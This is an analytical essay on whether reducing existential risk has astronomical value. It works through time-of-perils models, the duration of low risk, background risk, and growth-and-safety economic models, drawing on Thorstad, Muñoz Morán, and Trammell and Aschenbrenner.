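Cubic growth assumes that people settle space steadily in every direction and that each new region is about as valuable as earlier ones. The 1.2 billion v above requires this expansion to continue for a very long time. When the post-peril risk is 0.3%, the centuries that contribute most to the total are about a thousand centuries away, and each is worth about a billion v.

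Cubic growth can also start quickly or slowly. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney supposes that settlers travel at a tenth of the speed of light and that the average star supports 300 million people. The settled worlds would then take about six centuries to become as valuable as the Earth. Their value would still grow with the cube of time, but at any moment it would be about one two-hundredth of what the formula above assumes, so the 1.2 billion v would shrink to about 5 million v. Tarsney also describes a scenario in which people build computers around stars to run simulated minds, with the equivalent of 10^25 happy lives around each star. The total would then be vastly larger than the formula implies.

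The pessimist needs the risk to fall soon, but once it has, a delay before cubic growth begins matters much less. If the risk stayed at 20% per century, such a delay would matter a lot. With a post-peril risk of 0.3% per century, humanity has a 94% chance of surviving a further twenty centuries, so waiting that long for growth to begin would reduce the value by only about 6%. Tarsney likewise finds that delaying settlement by 500 years barely changes the results.

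Tarsney mainly compares two ways of spending $1 million, and the comparison suggests a more practical target than "astronomical" value. One is public health work in poor countries, which Tarsney expects to produce 10,000 years of healthy life. The other is reducing existential risk. Tarsney is deliberately pessimistic about this option and assumes that if everyone on Earth worked on nothing else for a thousand years, they would raise humanity's probability of surviving those years by just one percentage point. The $1 million buys a proportional share of that increase, or about two chances in a hundred trillion.

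With space settlement from about the year 3022, reducing existential risk is still the better option if the risk after that date is below about 0.0135% a year, or 1.3% per century. This figure also includes the chance that another civilisation would have taken humanity's place anyway. If humanity never leaves the Solar System and its value stays constant, the threshold is about one in 800,000 per century. From a starting risk of 20% per century, reaching the first threshold requires a fall by a factor of about 15, and reaching the second requires a fall by a factor of more than 100,000.

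The thresholds also depend heavily on how much the money can achieve. Tarsney considers a version in which $1 million lowers the risk by one in ten billion, and the Solar System eventually holds a hundred times as much value as today. Reducing the risk is then the better option as long as later risk stays below about 0.6% a year, or roughly 45% per century, so the risk would not have to fall at all. But this tests only whether reducing existential risk does more good than one excellent alternative, and an option could pass easily without being astronomically better.

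### High risk now, low risk later

In the time of perils model, a higher risk today can make reducing it more valuable. The formula for that value includes the term r(1 - r)^(N-1), which rises with r until r reaches 1/N and then falls. A higher risk gives people more danger to remove, but it also makes them less likely to survive the rest of the perilous period, and this second effect outweighs the first once r exceeds 1/N.

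These figures assume a post-peril risk of 0.01%. If the perilous period lasts two centuries, a cut of a tenth is worth about 20v when the perilous risk is 2% per century, 160v when it is 20%, and 250v when it is 50%, which is the turning point. If the period lasts ten centuries, the turning point is 10%, where the cut is worth 39v, and its value falls to 27v at a risk of 20%. If the period lasts fifty centuries, the turning point is 2%, where the cut is worth 7.5v, and its value falls to 0.1v at a risk of 20%.

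So a pessimist who expects the danger to end within five centuries is right that a proportional cut is more valuable when the risk is 20% than when it is lower. High risk in later centuries lowers the value of the cut. If someone raises their estimate for this century alone, the value of cutting this century's risk by a given fraction rises in exact proportion.

Removing one percentage point of risk is still worth less when risk is higher, because its value is about 0.01 × (1 - r)^(N-1) × V_SAFE. But the difference is small when the perilous period is short. If the period lasts two centuries, a percentage point is worth only about 18% less at a risk of 20% than at a risk of 2%, compared with 90% less on the Simple Model.

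In the model, ending the perilous period one century sooner also adds about r(1 - r)^(N-1) × V_SAFE, as much as removing all of this century's risk. With a perilous risk of 20%, two perilous centuries and a post-peril risk of 0.01%, that is about 1,600v. People who accept the hypothesis therefore have reason to look for ways to reach safety sooner, as well as ways to survive until then.

### Slower falls, second dangers and lasting effects

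In Thorstad's model, the risk drops all at once and stays low, but the actual risk might fall gradually, or rise again when a new danger appears. Muñoz Morán compares four paths for the risk: constant, gradually declining, a single time of perils, and two "great filters", or periods of high risk, separated by a calmer one. Combining these with five paths for the value of the future gives twenty scenarios. The fifth value path is logistic growth, which levels off at a high cap.

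The table gives the value of removing one ten-thousandth of the risk for one year, measured in years of the world as it is today.

| Growth in value | Constant risk | Gradual decline | Two great filters | Time of perils |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0015 | 0.0018 |
| Linear | 0.0005 | 0.0006 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Quadratic | 0.005 | 0.007 | 29 | 36 |
| Cubic | 0.07 | 0.11 | 8,820 | 10,900 |
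| Logistic | 36 | 41 | 1,400 | 1,720 |

If value is constant, the time of perils raises the value of this small action from less than an hour to about fifteen hours. The increase is modest because the risk after the perilous period in these calculations is 0.01% a year, or about 1% per century, the highest level in Thorstad's table. With cubic growth, the same fall in risk makes the action about 160,000 times as valuable. If the action is scaled up to cut risk by a tenth for a century, its value rises from 10,900 years to about 11 million centuries, close to the 12 million or so that the formula above gives for a perilous period of one century.

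With logistic growth, the fall in risk multiplies the value by only about 48. The fall matters less than with cubic growth because much of the logistic growth comes early.

The gradual decline adds very little, since at the rate Muñoz Morán uses, humanity will probably die out before the risk gets low. (The figures in this column are approximate, because the calculation covers only the first 100,000 years.) The speed of the decline matters a lot, even if the risk eventually reaches the same low level. If the risk starts at 20% and halves every century, humanity has about a 65% chance of surviving the whole decline. If it halves every ten centuries, the chance is about 4%, and if it halves every fifty, about one in 4.6 million.

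A second great filter lowers the value much less, by about a fifth. We should expect this if the second filter is another century with a 20% risk, which humanity has an 80% chance of surviving. The result in Thorstad's model also depends mainly on how many perilous centuries humanity must survive before it reaches most of the value, whether or not those centuries are consecutive. The pessimist can therefore allow for a few later emergencies, provided they are rare.

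Muñoz Morán also varies how long the effects of an action last. With constant value and a time of perils, an effect that lasts 50 years is worth about 50 times as much as one that lasts a year. Extending the effect to 500 years only slightly more than doubles its value, because most of the extra years come after the danger has passed, when little risk is left to remove. If there are two filters, very long effects are more useful, since they can also reduce the risk in the second.

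Rethink Priorities' summary of the work, *How bad would human extinction be?*, concludes that great value requires effects that last a relatively long time. This is not true in every scenario, since with cubic growth and a time of perils, an effect lasting a single year is already worth 10,900 years. The summary's other main conclusion is that reducing existential risk has vast value only in certain scenarios, each of which depends on many assumptions. This is better supported, since the results for effects lasting up to fifty years range from about an hour to about 546,000 years.

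The assumed post-peril risk strongly affects these results. Commenting on the version that Rethink Priorities posted online, one reader pointed out that a risk of 0.01% a year gives humanity only about one chance in 10^43 of surviving another million years after the perils end. The reader thought this amounted to assuming that a long-lived technological civilisation is impossible. Muñoz Morán replied that there was little data behind the chosen numbers and that a much lower risk might be more realistic, but also that the risk could rise. Another reader mentioned a guess by the researcher Carl Shulman that the long-run risk is about one in a million per century. If that guess were right and the perils lasted two centuries with a 20% risk in each, cutting this century's risk by a tenth would be worth about 16,000v, even if no later century were any better than this one.

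## How long must the risk stay low?

In the time of perils model, risk stays low forever after the perilous period. This assumption simplifies the mathematics, but the model's results depend heavily on it. To last a billion years, humanity would have to survive ten million centuries.

### The arithmetic of survival

The table shows the highest constant risk per century that gives humanity a chosen chance of lasting a chosen time.

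| Chance of lasting that long | 10,000 years | A million years | A billion years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.5% | 4.6 in 10,000 | 4.6 in 10 million |
| 50% | 0.7% | 7 in 100,000 | 7 in 100 million |
| 90% | 0.1% | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million |

For humanity to have an even chance of lasting a million years, the risk must fall from 20% by about 3.5 orders of magnitude, or by about 6.5 for a billion years. The required risk depends much more on how long we want humanity to last than on how sure we want to be that it will.

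Past experience can't show that any society is this safe. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites an estimate by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues that the natural risk of extinction is below one in 870,000 a year, or about 1.1 in 10,000 per century. The estimate draws on the record of large natural catastrophes and the survival of other mammals. The true risk may be far lower, but if it were at this upper limit, humanity would have about a 32% chance of lasting a million years and almost no chance of lasting a billion, even if people never endangered themselves.

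### A deep fall that doesn't last

Suppose that the post-peril risk stays low for L centuries. If each century is worth v, those centuries cannot add more than Lv to the value of the future, however low the risk is. Their expected value is

v(1 - r_l)[1 - (1 - r_l)^L]/r_l,

which approaches Lv as r_l approaches zero.

For example, suppose the risk falls to 0.01% after the perilous period but returns to 20% after a hundred centuries. The future is worth about 103v to people who have just come through the perilous period, compared with 9,999v if the low risk lasted forever. Removing the remaining 0.01% risk during those hundred centuries would add only about 0.5v. If the perilous period lasts two centuries, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 1.7v, compared with 160v if the low risk lasted forever.

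We can also calculate how long safety must last for the cut to have a given value. With two perilous centuries at 20%, the cut adds 1.6 percentage points to humanity's chance of reaching safety. For the cut to be worth 100v, safety must therefore last at least 6,250 centuries (625,000 years), about three times as long as *Homo sapiens* has existed, and for 1,000v it must last at least 6.25 million years. Both figures assume no risk during that time, so the real requirement is longer.

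Growth makes these periods much shorter. If value grows with the cube of time once the perils end, 22 centuries without risk would make the cut worth 1,000v, and about 125 would make it worth a million v, even if nothing of value came afterwards. In *Charting the precipice*, a report for Rethink Priorities, Bernard (2023) lists the scale and duration of the future that the argument needs among the questions for further study. These have to be studied together, because the duration needed depends on how fast value grows.

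### What a dangerous century costs

The risk might usually be low but occasionally return to a high level. Humanity is as likely to survive one century at 20% risk as about 2,230 centuries in a row at 0.01%. Dangerous centuries must therefore come less than about once in 2,200 centuries to add less than 0.01 percentage points to the average risk. They must be even rarer for humanity to have a good chance of lasting a billion years, because three centuries at 20% would reduce that chance to 51% even if every other century were perfectly safe.

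Suppose the post-peril risk is normally 0.01%, but each century has a 1% chance of being a dangerous one, with a risk of 20%. The value of the post-peril future then falls from 9,999v to about 475v.

A single dangerous century does much less harm than a recurring pattern of them, as in Muñoz Morán's scenario with two great filters. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) gives an example with one such century. If the present generation runs a risk of one in ten, at least 100,000 later generations would have to run no risk at all to "offset our misdeeds" and bring the average down to one in a million per century. The average is correct, but later generations do not have to make up for a danger that humanity has already survived, because their prospects depend only on the risks still ahead of them.

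Thorstad argues more broadly that relapses would be hard to prevent. Each generation bears only a tiny fraction of the loss from a catastrophe, since most of it falls on people who would have lived later. People are also often impatient and only moderately altruistic, and no generation can do much to monitor or punish its successors. A society would need to overcome these problems for thousands of centuries.

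The problem is smaller if the present danger is a transition risk, which people face once while passing through a change, rather than a state risk, which recurs for as long as a condition lasts. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, an online critique of Thorstad, gives the development of superintelligent AI as a possible example of a transition risk. If humanity survives that change, the risk may not persist, and nobody would have to keep it low. But a long series of risky transitions would have the same effect as a series of relapses.

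### A low plateau or a continuing decline?

Ord uses the term "existential security" for a condition in which existential risk is low and stays low. In *The Precipice*, he compares the total risk over humanity's future to a budget that all generations have to share. The risk does not have to reach zero, but a constant risk of 1% per century would use up the budget quickly, because humanity would last only about a hundred centuries on average. If the risk instead started at 1% and fell by a tenth each century, humanity would have a 90% chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe.

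Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the general condition for humanity to have some chance of never destroying itself. Leaving natural dangers aside, the risk added up over all future time must be finite. If the sum is infinite, a catastrophe is certain sooner or later. Over an endless future, any constant risk has an infinite sum, so the risk must keep falling towards zero quickly enough to keep the sum finite.

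A constant risk can still be low enough for a very long but limited future. At one in 100 trillion a year, the total risk over a trillion years is about 1%. Whether the risk levels off or keeps declining, humanity's chance of survival depends on the sum of the risks over the time it could otherwise exist. If the risk in each century is small, that sum must be about 0.7 or less for humanity to have at least an even chance of surviving.

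If the risk starts at 20% per century and falls by a tenth of its level each century, the risks for all centuries add up to 2, and humanity's chance of surviving indefinitely is only about 12%. That is still high enough to make reducing the risk enormously valuable.

An even slower decline can be enough. Suppose the risk in century i is 0.2/i, which is 20% in this century, 10% in the next, 2% in the tenth and 0.2% in the hundredth. The probability of surviving n centuries is then roughly 0.86/n^0.2, which is 54% for ten centuries, 34% for a hundred and 3.4% for ten million. In expectation, humanity survives about 427,000 of those ten million centuries. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is therefore worth about 10,700v, even though every century has the same value and the risk never drops suddenly.

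So the pessimist does not need the time of perils to end sharply, but the risk must fall fairly fast at first and keep falling. If it stopped falling in the hundredth century and stayed at 0.2%, humanity could expect to survive only about 210 centuries. If the risk in century i were 0.2/√i instead, it would take a hundred centuries to reach 2%, and humanity could expect to survive only about fifteen.

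Some people might expect a decline like 0.2/i because of Lindy's law, the observation that the longer a technology has lasted, the longer it will probably last. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), a paper about how long detectable signs of alien technology might last, shows that if a thing's expected remaining life is proportional to its age, its lifetime follows a power law. Its risk of ending is then inversely proportional to its age, as in the example.

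However, the law gives little support to the example's numbers. The paper's version implies a risk greater than 1/i, which is more than five times the example's 0.2/i. The result also depends on how we measure humanity's age. Suppose that humanity's expected remaining life equals its age. If we count from the origin of the species, the risk is now about 0.1% per century, which contradicts existential risk pessimism. If we count from the first atomic explosion, humanity can expect to last less than another century.

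### A millionth of a percentage point

In *Three mistakes*, Thorstad argues that well-known estimates of the value of reducing existential risk obscure how long the risk must stay low. His main example comes from Bostrom, who imagined a billion people living on Earth at any time for another billion years, or about 10^16 lives of a hundred years each. Bostrom inferred that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point, or one in 100 million, is worth at least a hundred million lives.

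Thorstad replies that this reasoning makes sense only for cumulative risk, the probability that a catastrophe happens at some time during the whole billion years. If the risk per century is r, the cumulative risk over N centuries is

1 - (1 - r)^N.

If humanity is practically certain not to survive a billion years (ten million centuries), reducing that cumulative risk by one in 100 million means raising the probability of survival to one in 100 million. This requires a risk per century, r, of about 1.8 in a million. (The paper gives 1.6 in a million, but its own formula gives 1.84.) This risk is about 100,000 times lower than 20%, and it must stay that low for the whole billion years. A seemingly tiny reduction in cumulative risk therefore requires an enormous reduction in the risk per century. Thorstad adds that people today may be able to affect the risk in this century and perhaps the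 next few, but probably not the risk a million centuries from now.

This is a fair objection if the action has to make every later century safe by itself. But the action may only need to get humanity through this century, if later centuries will be safe anyway. Suppose humanity has an even chance of lasting a billion years if it survives this century. Lowering this century's risk by two in 100 million lowers the cumulative risk by one in 100 million. The action can therefore be as small as Bostrom's wording suggests, but the assumption about later centuries is very strong, since it requires an average risk of about 7 in 100 million per century.

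Eevee and Thorstad (2023) posted a version of the argument online as *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, and a reader, Dan Keys, made a similar point there. Keys imagined someone who gives humanity a 1% chance of surviving the next thousand years and, if it does, a 0.01% chance of lasting a billion years. Raising the first probability from 1% to 1.01% would achieve Bostrom's reduction without changing the second.

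Thorstad answered that a further reduction of one in 100 million would be hard even if the cumulative risk were already lower than he believes. That is not always true. If humanity already had an even chance of lasting a billion years, cutting the risk in each century by about three parts in 100 million of its existing level would achieve that reduction. He also answered, more persuasively, that anyone who thinks humanity has a better than one in 100 million chance of lasting that long is making a strong claim about the risk per century and should defend it. If technology drives the risk and keeps advancing rapidly, we need some reason to expect the risk to decline.

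The chance of surviving the whole billion years is also a poor measure of the value of reducing risk. At a risk of 1.84 in a million per century, that chance is only one in 100 million, but humanity would still survive for about 543,000 centuries on average. Cutting the risk in every century from 20% to that level would add more than five million times as many lives as Bostrom's hundred million. Thorstad's figure is therefore the risk needed for one particular way of gaining a hundred million lives, and a higher risk could be low enough if the gain came in other ways.

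### The other dangers

Thorstad's second objection concerns background risk, which is the risk from dangers that an action leaves unchanged. Preventing an engineered pandemic gives humanity a long future only if no war or other disaster destroys humanity soon afterward.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimated the value of spending $250 billion to reduce the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1%. They assumed that preventing extinction would save ten billion people's lives in each of the next 10,000 centuries. Using one of three methods, they estimated this risk at 5 to 14 in 100,000 per century, which implied a cost of $18 to $50 per year of life saved.

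Thorstad keeps their other numbers but adds background risk. Let b be the biological risk in a century and r the total risk. If the spending reduces b by 1% in this century only, it saves an expected

10^12 × 0.01b/r

years of life, because there are 10^12 years of life in a century with ten billion people. At a total risk of 20%, the cost rises to between about $35,000 and $100,000 per year of life. At 1%, it is between about $1,800 and $5,000. Thorstad compares these costs with about $100 for the best global health programmes.

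At a risk of 20% per century, preventing a catastrophe gives humanity an expected five centuries, counting the present one, instead of 10,000 centuries, so the benefit falls by a factor of 2,000. Thorstad also calculates the cost if the spending cuts biological risk in every century, and gets $7,100 to $20,000 per year of life when the total risk is 20%. He thinks this is what Millett and Snyder-Beattie meant. But their formula counts the catastrophes expected in a single century, so the figures for a cut in this century alone are closer to what they calculated.

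If the other dangers disappear after this century, the original estimate is much closer to the truth. To match the $100 benchmark, the later risk must be below roughly 2 to 6 in 10,000 per century, depending on the biological risk. That is about 2.5 to 3 orders of magnitude below 20%.

Background risk especially lowers the estimated value of actions that are assumed to have permanent effects. *Sensitive assumptions in longtermist modeling* (Murphy 2024) plots the value of such actions under different assumptions. Raising the total risk from 0.2% to 1.2% per century can more than cancel the gain from making the reduction in risk ten times as large. The value of lowering the risk by a fixed amount in every century is roughly proportional to 1/r², where r is the total risk per century, so a sixfold increase in risk divides that value by about 36.

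Murphy also lets the effect of an action fade. If the effect retains 99% of its strength from one century to the next, the action's value can fall by 80% to 97%. The effect takes about 69 centuries to halve, but when the risk is low, most of the value of a permanent reduction comes from much later centuries. At a constant risk of 0.2%, fading at this rate removes about 83% of the value, compared with about 4% at a risk of 20%, where humanity probably won't survive long enough for the fading to matter. Fading also matters little if the time of perils is short, because the action does most of its good before its effect has had time to fade.

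Most replies to Thorstad accept the arithmetic but reject the assumption of a constant high risk. Bentham's Bulldog suggests a 10% chance that humanity could reach a state of almost no risk, and a further 10% chance that it would get there if we prevent a catastrophe now. Together these reduce the value of preventing the catastrophe by a factor of 100, which is small compared with the number of lives that might follow. A commenter replied that the case then depends on extra assumptions, including a technology that could remove almost every other danger. Thorstad had already objected in his reply to Keys that probability assignments are "statements in need of argument".

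A contributor to the online discussion *Is there actually a standard or convincing response to David* suggests that the main effect of work against extinction may be to delay it slightly. The models assume that preventing a catastrophe in this century leaves the risk in later centuries unchanged. If the same catastrophe becomes more likely in the next century, preventing it now gains little, even if a very long period of safety follows that century.

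Uncertainty about the risk can also make long survival more likely than a single best estimate implies. *Extinction risk and longtermism* starts from the Stern Review, a British government report on climate change, which assumed a 0.1% risk of extinction each year. At that rate, humanity has less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000 years. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thought the figure at least ten times too high. If we give equal weight to Stern's rate and one ten times lower, the chance of surviving 10,000 years is about 18%, whereas the average of the two rates would give only 0.4%. Nearly all of the 18% comes from the chance that the lower rate is correct. A pessimist can use the same reasoning without expecting the risk to fall, but only if they accept that today's risk may be much lower than 20%.

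## Would a wiser and richer world make itself that safe?

Some people expect growing wisdom to make humanity as safe as the models require. Others expect growing wealth to do so, because richer people will pay more for safety.

### Growing wiser

Sagan warned that if people went on gaining power without wisdom, "we will surely destroy ourselves". Later writers have tried to say what growing wiser would involve.

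*High risk, low reward* quotes Bostrom's remark that an optimist could expect humanity's "sanity level" to rise over this century, as prejudices recede and people get used to thinking about global risks. Ord treats humanity as a single agent that is still young and could acquire "civilisational virtues" such as prudence, patience, compassion and unity. A group can have virtues that most of its members lack. For example, a country with an independent central bank may manage its money more patiently than its voters would.

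Thorstad's main complaint is that this argument contains little detail. Neither Sagan nor Ord explains why wisdom should grow so much, or how it would reduce the risk by so much. The trends Bostrom mentions are moderate and familiar, and he attributes the hope only to an optimist.

Thorstad then looks more closely at patience and unity. Some governments have appointed commissioners or set up citizens' assemblies to speak for future generations, and these efforts have drawn more attention to climate change. But Thorstad doubts that such reforms could lead a largely impatient public to make great sacrifices for people in the far future. Voters might well reject a government much more patient than they are.

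### What unity could achieve

Thorstad concludes that unity could make reducing the risk at most twenty times as important to many countries, which is far less than the pessimist needs. A country that cares only about its own citizens ignores most of the harm a global catastrophe would do. If it has 5% of the world's people, joining a united world would multiply the loss it takes into account by twenty, and Thorstad says that many countries are at least this large.

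Only India and China have more than 5% of the world's people. The United States has about 4%, and Britain has less than 1%, so its factor would be over a hundred. But the largest countries matter most here, and for them a factor of twenty is about right or too high.

It is less clear that a twentyfold incentive can produce only a twentyfold fall in risk. Suppose that each halving of the risk costs the same amount. People should keep paying for halvings until the next one would prevent too little expected harm to justify its cost. If they count twenty times as much harm, they will stop at a risk twenty times lower. If each halving costs more than the last, they will stop sooner. So Thorstad's limit holds when each halving costs at least as much as the one before.

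Other measures are all or nothing. Suppose the world values avoiding a catastrophe at $600 trillion, and a $10 trillion programme would cut the risk from 20% to 0.002%. The programme is worth about $120 trillion to the whole world but only $6 trillion to a country that bears 5% of the loss. No such country would pay for it alone, but a united world would, reducing the risk by a factor of 10,000.

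Unity might also remove some causes of danger. Countries build nuclear weapons largely because they fear one another, and they would have less reason to build them if they were united, though a world government would bring its own dangers.

The effects of different virtues can also multiply. If people discount future benefits by 2% a year, an endless stream of equal yearly benefits is worth 50 times one year's benefit today. At 0.1%, it is worth 1,000 times. That much extra patience would make the incentive another twenty times stronger, or four hundred times stronger when combined with unity.

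Thorstad's calculation therefore doesn't rule out a very large fall in risk. But the replies to it depend on either a cheap and extremely effective programme or a large change in how patient people are, and the wisdom argument gives no particular reason to expect either.

### Why richer people buy more safety

The argument from wealth is more precise, and Thorstad considers it among the best arguments for the time of perils hypothesis. It begins with pollution, which usually increases as countries industrialise. As people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose from a damaged environment, so they become more willing to pay for clean air and water. Some economists think that pollution therefore rises with income and then falls, following an upside-down U known as the environmental Kuznets curve. Thorstad accepts that this effect may be enough to prevent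 warming of 10 to 20°C, which might threaten human survival, but not to prevent a great deal of lesser harm.

In 2019 Aschenbrenner extended this reasoning to existential risk, in a paper he later rewrote with Trammell. In the original model, one sector of the economy produces consumption goods, C. Another produces safety goods, H, such as pollution controls, secure laboratories and treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons. Each sector has workers, who produce the goods, and scientists, who improve its technology. The risk of an existential catastrophe each year is

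δC^ε H^(-β),

where δ is a constant. A 1% rise in consumption raises the risk by about ε%, and a 1% rise in safety lowers it by about β%.

For example, suppose ε is 0.4, β is 0.3 and the risk is now 0.1% a year. If consumption and safety both grow by 2% a year, the risk grows by about 0.2% a year, and a catastrophe is certain sooner or later. Now suppose society moves workers and scientists into the safety sector, so that consumption grows by only 1% a year and safety by 3%. The risk then falls by about 0.5% a year. The risks for all future years add up to about 0.2, which gives humanity an 82% chance of never destroying itself. But the risk takes about 1,400 years to become a thousand times lower.

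Whether people will choose the safer path depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If γ is 1, a 1% rise in consumption adds the same amount to the well-being of rich and poor people. If γ is 1.5, the value of a 1% rise falls by about 29% every time someone's consumption doubles. Being alive does not lose value in this way, so if γ is above 1, then as people get richer they will give up a larger share of their income for the same reduction in their risk of death.

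They don't have to care about distant generations to do this. Aschenbrenner assumes that people are selfish and impatient, and that society divides its resources in the way that is best for a typical person.

### When does the risk fall fast enough?

The answer also depends on how productive research is. A larger population includes more scientists, who produce more ideas that everyone can use. Let R be the percentage by which output per person grows in the long run for each 1% of population growth. Aschenbrenner's results give the following conditions for humanity to have some chance of never destroying itself.

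| Strength of the two effects | γ is 1 or less | γ is above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| ε < β | Some chance | Some chance |
| β ≤ ε < β(1 + R) | Catastrophe certain | Some chance |
| ε ≥ β(1 + R) | Catastrophe certain | Catastrophe certain |

In the top row, safety has the stronger effect, so the risk falls even if the share of resources devoted to it never changes. In the middle row, an economy that grows without changing its priorities becomes increasingly dangerous. Only a large and continuing shift towards safety can prevent a catastrophe, and people make that shift quickly enough only if γ is above 1. In the bottom row, a growing population creates more danger than research can offset, even if almost everyone works on safety.

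Most of the evidence Aschenbrenner cites puts γ above 1. He thinks ε is probably larger than β, because both the risk and the effort to reduce it seem to have grown over the past century, but he could not find good data on safety spending. Estimates of R range from 0.5 to 2, so the bottom row, a case he calls "surprisingly possible", begins between 1.5β and 3β.

In Aschenbrenner's simulation of the middle row, the risk is 0.1% a year today and keeps rising for centuries before it falls, and humanity has a 19.3% chance of lasting survival. He warns that the process could take hundreds or thousands of years, so the prediction is hard to test. The simulation also assumes that the population grows by 1% a year throughout, which would make it about 20,000 times larger after a thousand years.

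### When technology itself is dangerous

Thorstad objects that the model is wrong to treat consumption as the cause of existential risk. Pessimists mostly fear engineered pandemics and advanced AI, and these dangers depend much more on what people know how to make than on how much they consume. In the original model, technology increases risk only by increasing consumption. People can therefore make themselves safer by moving workers out of consumer goods factories, but this would do little to stop someone from building a virus.

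Trammell and Aschenbrenner changed this in their version of December 2024. Technology, A, is now the largest amount people could consume. They actually consume a fraction x of it and give up the rest for safety, either by paying for protection or by banning dangerous products. The yearly risk is

δA^α x^β,

where β now measures how strongly the risk depends on x. Better technology therefore raises the risk directly unless people respond. The paper mentions Thorstad's criticism of the earlier draft, and its authors believe that the new model survives it.

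They are right about the form of the objection, but much of its substance remains. The model assumes that β is greater than α, and the paper's main example sets α to 1 and β to 2. In that example, if technology doubles and people still consume the same fraction of what they could, the risk doubles. If they halve that fraction, so that they consume as much as before, the risk falls to half its original level. In the model, people can therefore always more than offset the danger from new technology by giving up the extra consumption it makes possible.

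This is plausible for pollution, since a country can spend the gains from growth on cleaner production. It is less obvious for a technology that lets a few people create a deadly virus, because giving up consumption might not prevent a catastrophe, however much was given up. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that if β were no greater than α, a catastrophe would be unavoidable unless consumption fell towards zero.

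They offer some evidence that β is large. Shulman and the philosopher Elliott Thornley estimated that well-chosen spending of $400 billion over a decade would cut the risk for that decade from 1.85% to 1.75% or less. This would reduce the risk by at least 5% for less than a thousandth of the world's consumption, which implies that β is above 86 at today's level of spending. But the estimate is a judgment about what such spending could do, and it provides no evidence about α or about whether much larger sacrifices would work as well.

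Thorstad also objects that safety research can create new dangers. People can't prevent a large asteroid impact, which could cause human extinction, just by assigning more workers to the problem. They would need technology to deflect the asteroid. But the same technology could push a harmless asteroid towards the Earth, and Ord thinks developing it would probably increase the risk.

Asteroids are a weak example, because they contribute almost nothing to a risk of 20%, and people can decide not to develop the technology. The objection is more serious for biology, where research that helps people make vaccines may also help them make weapons. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, quotes the mathematician John von Neumann's 1955 remark that "it is never possible to separate the lions from the lambs". In the original model, safety technology has no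 harmful uses. The later model allows for them, because α measures the combined effect of all new technology. But the more dangerous safety research is, the harder it is to believe that β is greater than α.

### How much growth would safety take?

In the later model, humanity has some chance of lasting survival if β is greater than α, γ is above 1 and technology grows at a steady rate. In the paper's simulation, γ is 1.5 and technology grows by 2% a year. The risk is 0.1% in 2024 and rises to about 0.165% around 2049, when people start to give up consumption for safety. It then falls by roughly 0.4% a year. From 2024 onwards, humanity has about a 65% chance of never destroying itself.

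This would be almost enough for the pessimist's argument. Cutting the risk over the next hundred years by a tenth would raise the chance of lasting survival by about 0.9 percentage points. If humanity could otherwise last a billion years, that increase would be worth about 90,000v, even if no later century is better than this one. If the risk started at 20% per century and the whole path rose in proportion, the chance of lasting survival would fall to about 38%, though people in the model would respond to the greater danger by acting sooner.

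But the fall in risk depends on extraordinary growth. With these numbers, each tenfold fall in risk requires technology to multiply people's potential consumption by 100,000. Reaching a risk of 0.01% per century would take about 1,850 years from the peak, and potential consumption would have to grow by a factor of about 10^16. If growth stopped a thousand years after the peak, the risk would remain at about 0.3% per century, and the rest of the future would be worth only about 330v.

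Slower growth might not be enough. If technology grows as a power of time, humanity has a chance of lasting survival in the model only if that power is greater than five. Cubic growth, which Sittler considers the fastest a civilisation can sustain in the long run, would be too slow.

The sacrifices are also extreme. A century after the peak, people would give up about 70% of what they could consume. After a thousand years, they would consume less than a hundred-thousandth of what they could. They would still be much richer than people today, because their potential consumption would have grown so much, but no society has ever devoted nearly all its resources to safety.

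Other assumptions are more favorable to the hypothesis. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also model a case in which people protect each dangerous activity with several safeguards that fail independently. With the same values for growth and γ, the risk then falls by about 1% a year in the long run, so a thousandfold fall requires about 700 years and a millionfold increase in potential consumption. This is much easier but still takes longer than the few centuries that believers in a time of perils usually expect.

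A high γ also limits how much better life can become. In the main simulation, no amount of wealth could make a year of life more than about 1.5 times as good as it is today. Later centuries could still be far more valuable, but mainly because they contained more people.

### Who would pay for it?

Both versions of the model assume that society chooses the best policy for its members. Thorstad doubts that it would, because safety from existential risk is a global public good. Everyone benefits from it whether or not they pay, so each country would prefer that others pay for it. Aschenbrenner makes the same point in the original paper and warns against treating the curve as a forecast of what countries will do. He suggests that it shows the best that well-designed institutions could achieve with an impatient public.

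We can use the later model to estimate how much this matters. Suppose twenty equally large countries each decide how much to spend on safety, and each counts only its own share of the loss from a catastrophe. They would start to act about a century later than a united world, and the peak risk would be more than seven times as high. The chance of lasting survival would fall from about 65% to at most 3%.

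This also changes the significance of Thorstad's factor of twenty. In the long run, uniting the countries would lower the risk in any given year only about elevenfold. But growing wealth would already be lowering the risk, and a united world would be far more likely to survive until the risk became low. So unity could greatly improve humanity's chances of survival without producing the whole fall in risk.

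There is some evidence that richer societies put more weight on safety. Citing other economists, Clancy notes that health has taken a growing share of spending and research, that the cost of complying with major health, safety and environmental rules has risen sharply since 1970, and that research spending on alternative energy has also risen sharply. But much of this spending protects the people who pay for it, or at least their own country. People who buy better medical care as they get richer may still leave preventing global catastrophes to others.

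Rivalry between countries is a deeper problem. In the online discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, Shulman argues that countries, however rich, may spend money on war and dangerous technology because they fear being conquered. If so, greater wealth could make things worse, because people who care more about survival than about extra consumption may buy more weapons as well as protection against pandemics.

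### Should science go faster?

If growing wealth will eventually make humanity safe, faster growth might be better. Trammell and Aschenbrenner calculate that jumping ten years ahead would raise the chance of lasting survival by about 0.7 percentage points, because humanity would skip ten years of risk. If technology stopped advancing, the risk would never fall and a catastrophe would eventually be certain. In a newer version of their paper from December 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate that minimises total risk is typically positive and may easily be high.

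These results apply when the danger comes from having a technology, but they are less clear when it comes from developing one. The newer version, as quoted in a business newsletter (2PM's *Strategy*, 2026), acknowledges that faster growth increases the risk from developing technology if running more experiments at once makes each one more dangerous.
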